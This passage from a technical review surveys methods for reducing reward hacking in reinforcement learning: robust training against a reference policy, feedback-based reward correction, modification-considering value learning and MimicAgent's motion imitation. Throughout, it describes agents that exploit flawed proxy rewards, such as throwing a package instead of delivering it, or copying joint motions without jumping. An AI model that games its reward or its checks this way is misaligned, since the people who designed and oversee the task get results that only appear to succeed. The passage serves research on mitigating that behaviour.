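Robust training lowered the true reward in the traffic and tomato tasks but greatly improved the worst case in three of the four tasks. Every worst case is still negative, though, and the reference policy scores exactly 0 by this formula, so the trained policies are not guaranteed to beat it. A perfect optimiser could always choose the reference policy, so training must have stopped well short of the best solution.

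A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many implausible rewards. Its worst-case values were 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic task. They fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the possible rewards could also include features of the true reward that were missing from the proxy. This version also gives the weights of the worst reward, which could help an engineer see which terms need attention.

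Both versions need a value for $r$, which engineers don't know. The paper's solution is to train with several values and keep the policy with the best worst case, which doesn't require the true reward. The chosen policies beat the reference policy in every environment. But 23 of the 36 settings tried across the four tasks in the table produced a lower true reward than the reference policy, which the paper defines as reward hacking. Engineers could instead estimate $r$ by having people score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

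### Correcting the reward during training

Caution is unnecessary where the proxy reward is correct. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that keeps the proxy and learns a correction for the parts that are wrong. In each round, people compare runs of the newly trained policy with runs of a reference policy, which may be mediocre. The method keeps the correction near zero where the proxy already agrees with people. Where they disagree, it tends to lower the reward of the worse run, so it would penalise a throw and leave the reward for pushing unchanged. On Pan and colleagues' benchmark tasks, this took substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The method still depends on people being able to recognise bad runs.

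*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that requires no reference policy but does need some early experience that contains no hacking. When a reward differs from what the agent predicted, the agent simulates two short training runs, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both resulting policies with its current estimate of future reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

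In three simulated robot tasks with faults planted in the reward, this method worked about as well as training on the true reward, and random actions supplied enough early experience. One fault gave a robot arm 50 points for keeping its tip in a small region for 15 frames. Such a bonus is rare and surprising, but a thrown package earns the ordinary reward for reaching the target, so the program might predict that reward correctly and never run the check.

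### Writing a motion instead of a reward

Nayak, Parameswaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *MimicAgent* that people and language models find it much easier to describe a movement than to write a reward for it. Their system takes a request such as a forward flip for a four-legged robot with wheels. A language model plans the movement in words, then writes code that sets the position of the body and feet at each moment. The system checks the poses for general faults, such as feet below the floor or joints beyond their limits, and the model gets up to three rounds of repairs. This stage does not account for physics, so the robot may be unable to perform the motion exactly.

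Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to follow the motion as closely as physics allows. The reward has the same form for every skill:

$$r_t = \sum_m w_m \exp(-k_m e_t^m) + \text{penalties}$$

Each $e_t^m$ is a squared error, for example in joint angles or body position, and the penalties discourage behavior such as jerky actions. Nobody has to write a reward or a fitness score for the new skill.

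Nayak and colleagues compared MimicAgent with Eureka on seven skills. Eureka tried 80 candidate rewards per skill, guided by fitness scores the researchers had written by hand. Fifty-seven people then rated videos from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the request. MimicAgent's trot scored 1.8 points higher than Eureka's, and its front and side flips each scored 3.5 points higher. Eureka scored 1.7 points higher on a movement in which the robot twists from side to side in shrinking swings. Both systems did poorly at bounding. They used similar amounts of computing, 51 GPU hours per skill for MimicAgent and 46 for Eureka. The comparison depends partly on how good the hand-written fitness scores were.

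In a larger test with 65 skills, 95% of the motions written with Claude Fable 5.1 passed the automatic checks, and people judged that 87% matched the request. Of 51 policies trained on motions from a weaker model, Sonnet 5, 47 counted as successful. People had judged only about 42 of Sonnet's motions to match their requests, so the test for policies was probably looser. On the real robot, five skills succeeded in 23 of 25 trials.

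The four failed policies show that the imitation reward is a proxy too. All four skills involved jumping or turning on the spot. A robot that moves its joints as in the reference motion but doesn't jump or turn would still get between 96.5% and 99.3% of the full tracking reward, so the reward does little to encourage the difficult part. Some of the reference motions also kept the robot in the air longer than gravity allows.

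The reference motion is itself a language model's guess at what the person wants. For the package task, it would also leave out the package, so a robot could copy the hand movements of a perfect delivery and arrive at the target without it.

### Adding caution to a reward search

None of these experiments uses a cautious training method inside an automated reward search. MimicAgent replaces the search, and the other methods start from a single reward or a proxy that people have chosen.

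If an occupancy penalty cut the exploit rate in the earlier example from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that a search through 400 candidates finds an exploit would fall from 98% to 33%. But engineers often turn to reward search because no existing policy can do the task, and then there is no good reference policy to stay close to. A policy trained to copy a generated motion might serve as the reference for some tasks.

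Each candidate reward also has its own correlation with the true reward. If engineers made noisy estimates of these correlations from a small sample and kept the candidate with the highest, they would tend to overestimate its correlation and set the penalty too low. They would also have to fix the penalty's strength before the search starts, because a search that could adjust it would select a weak penalty whenever leaving the reference behaviour raised the fitness score.

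The fitness score would still determine the winner. If the reference policy sometimes pushes roughly, the penalty allows rough pushing, and a delivery check won't reject it.
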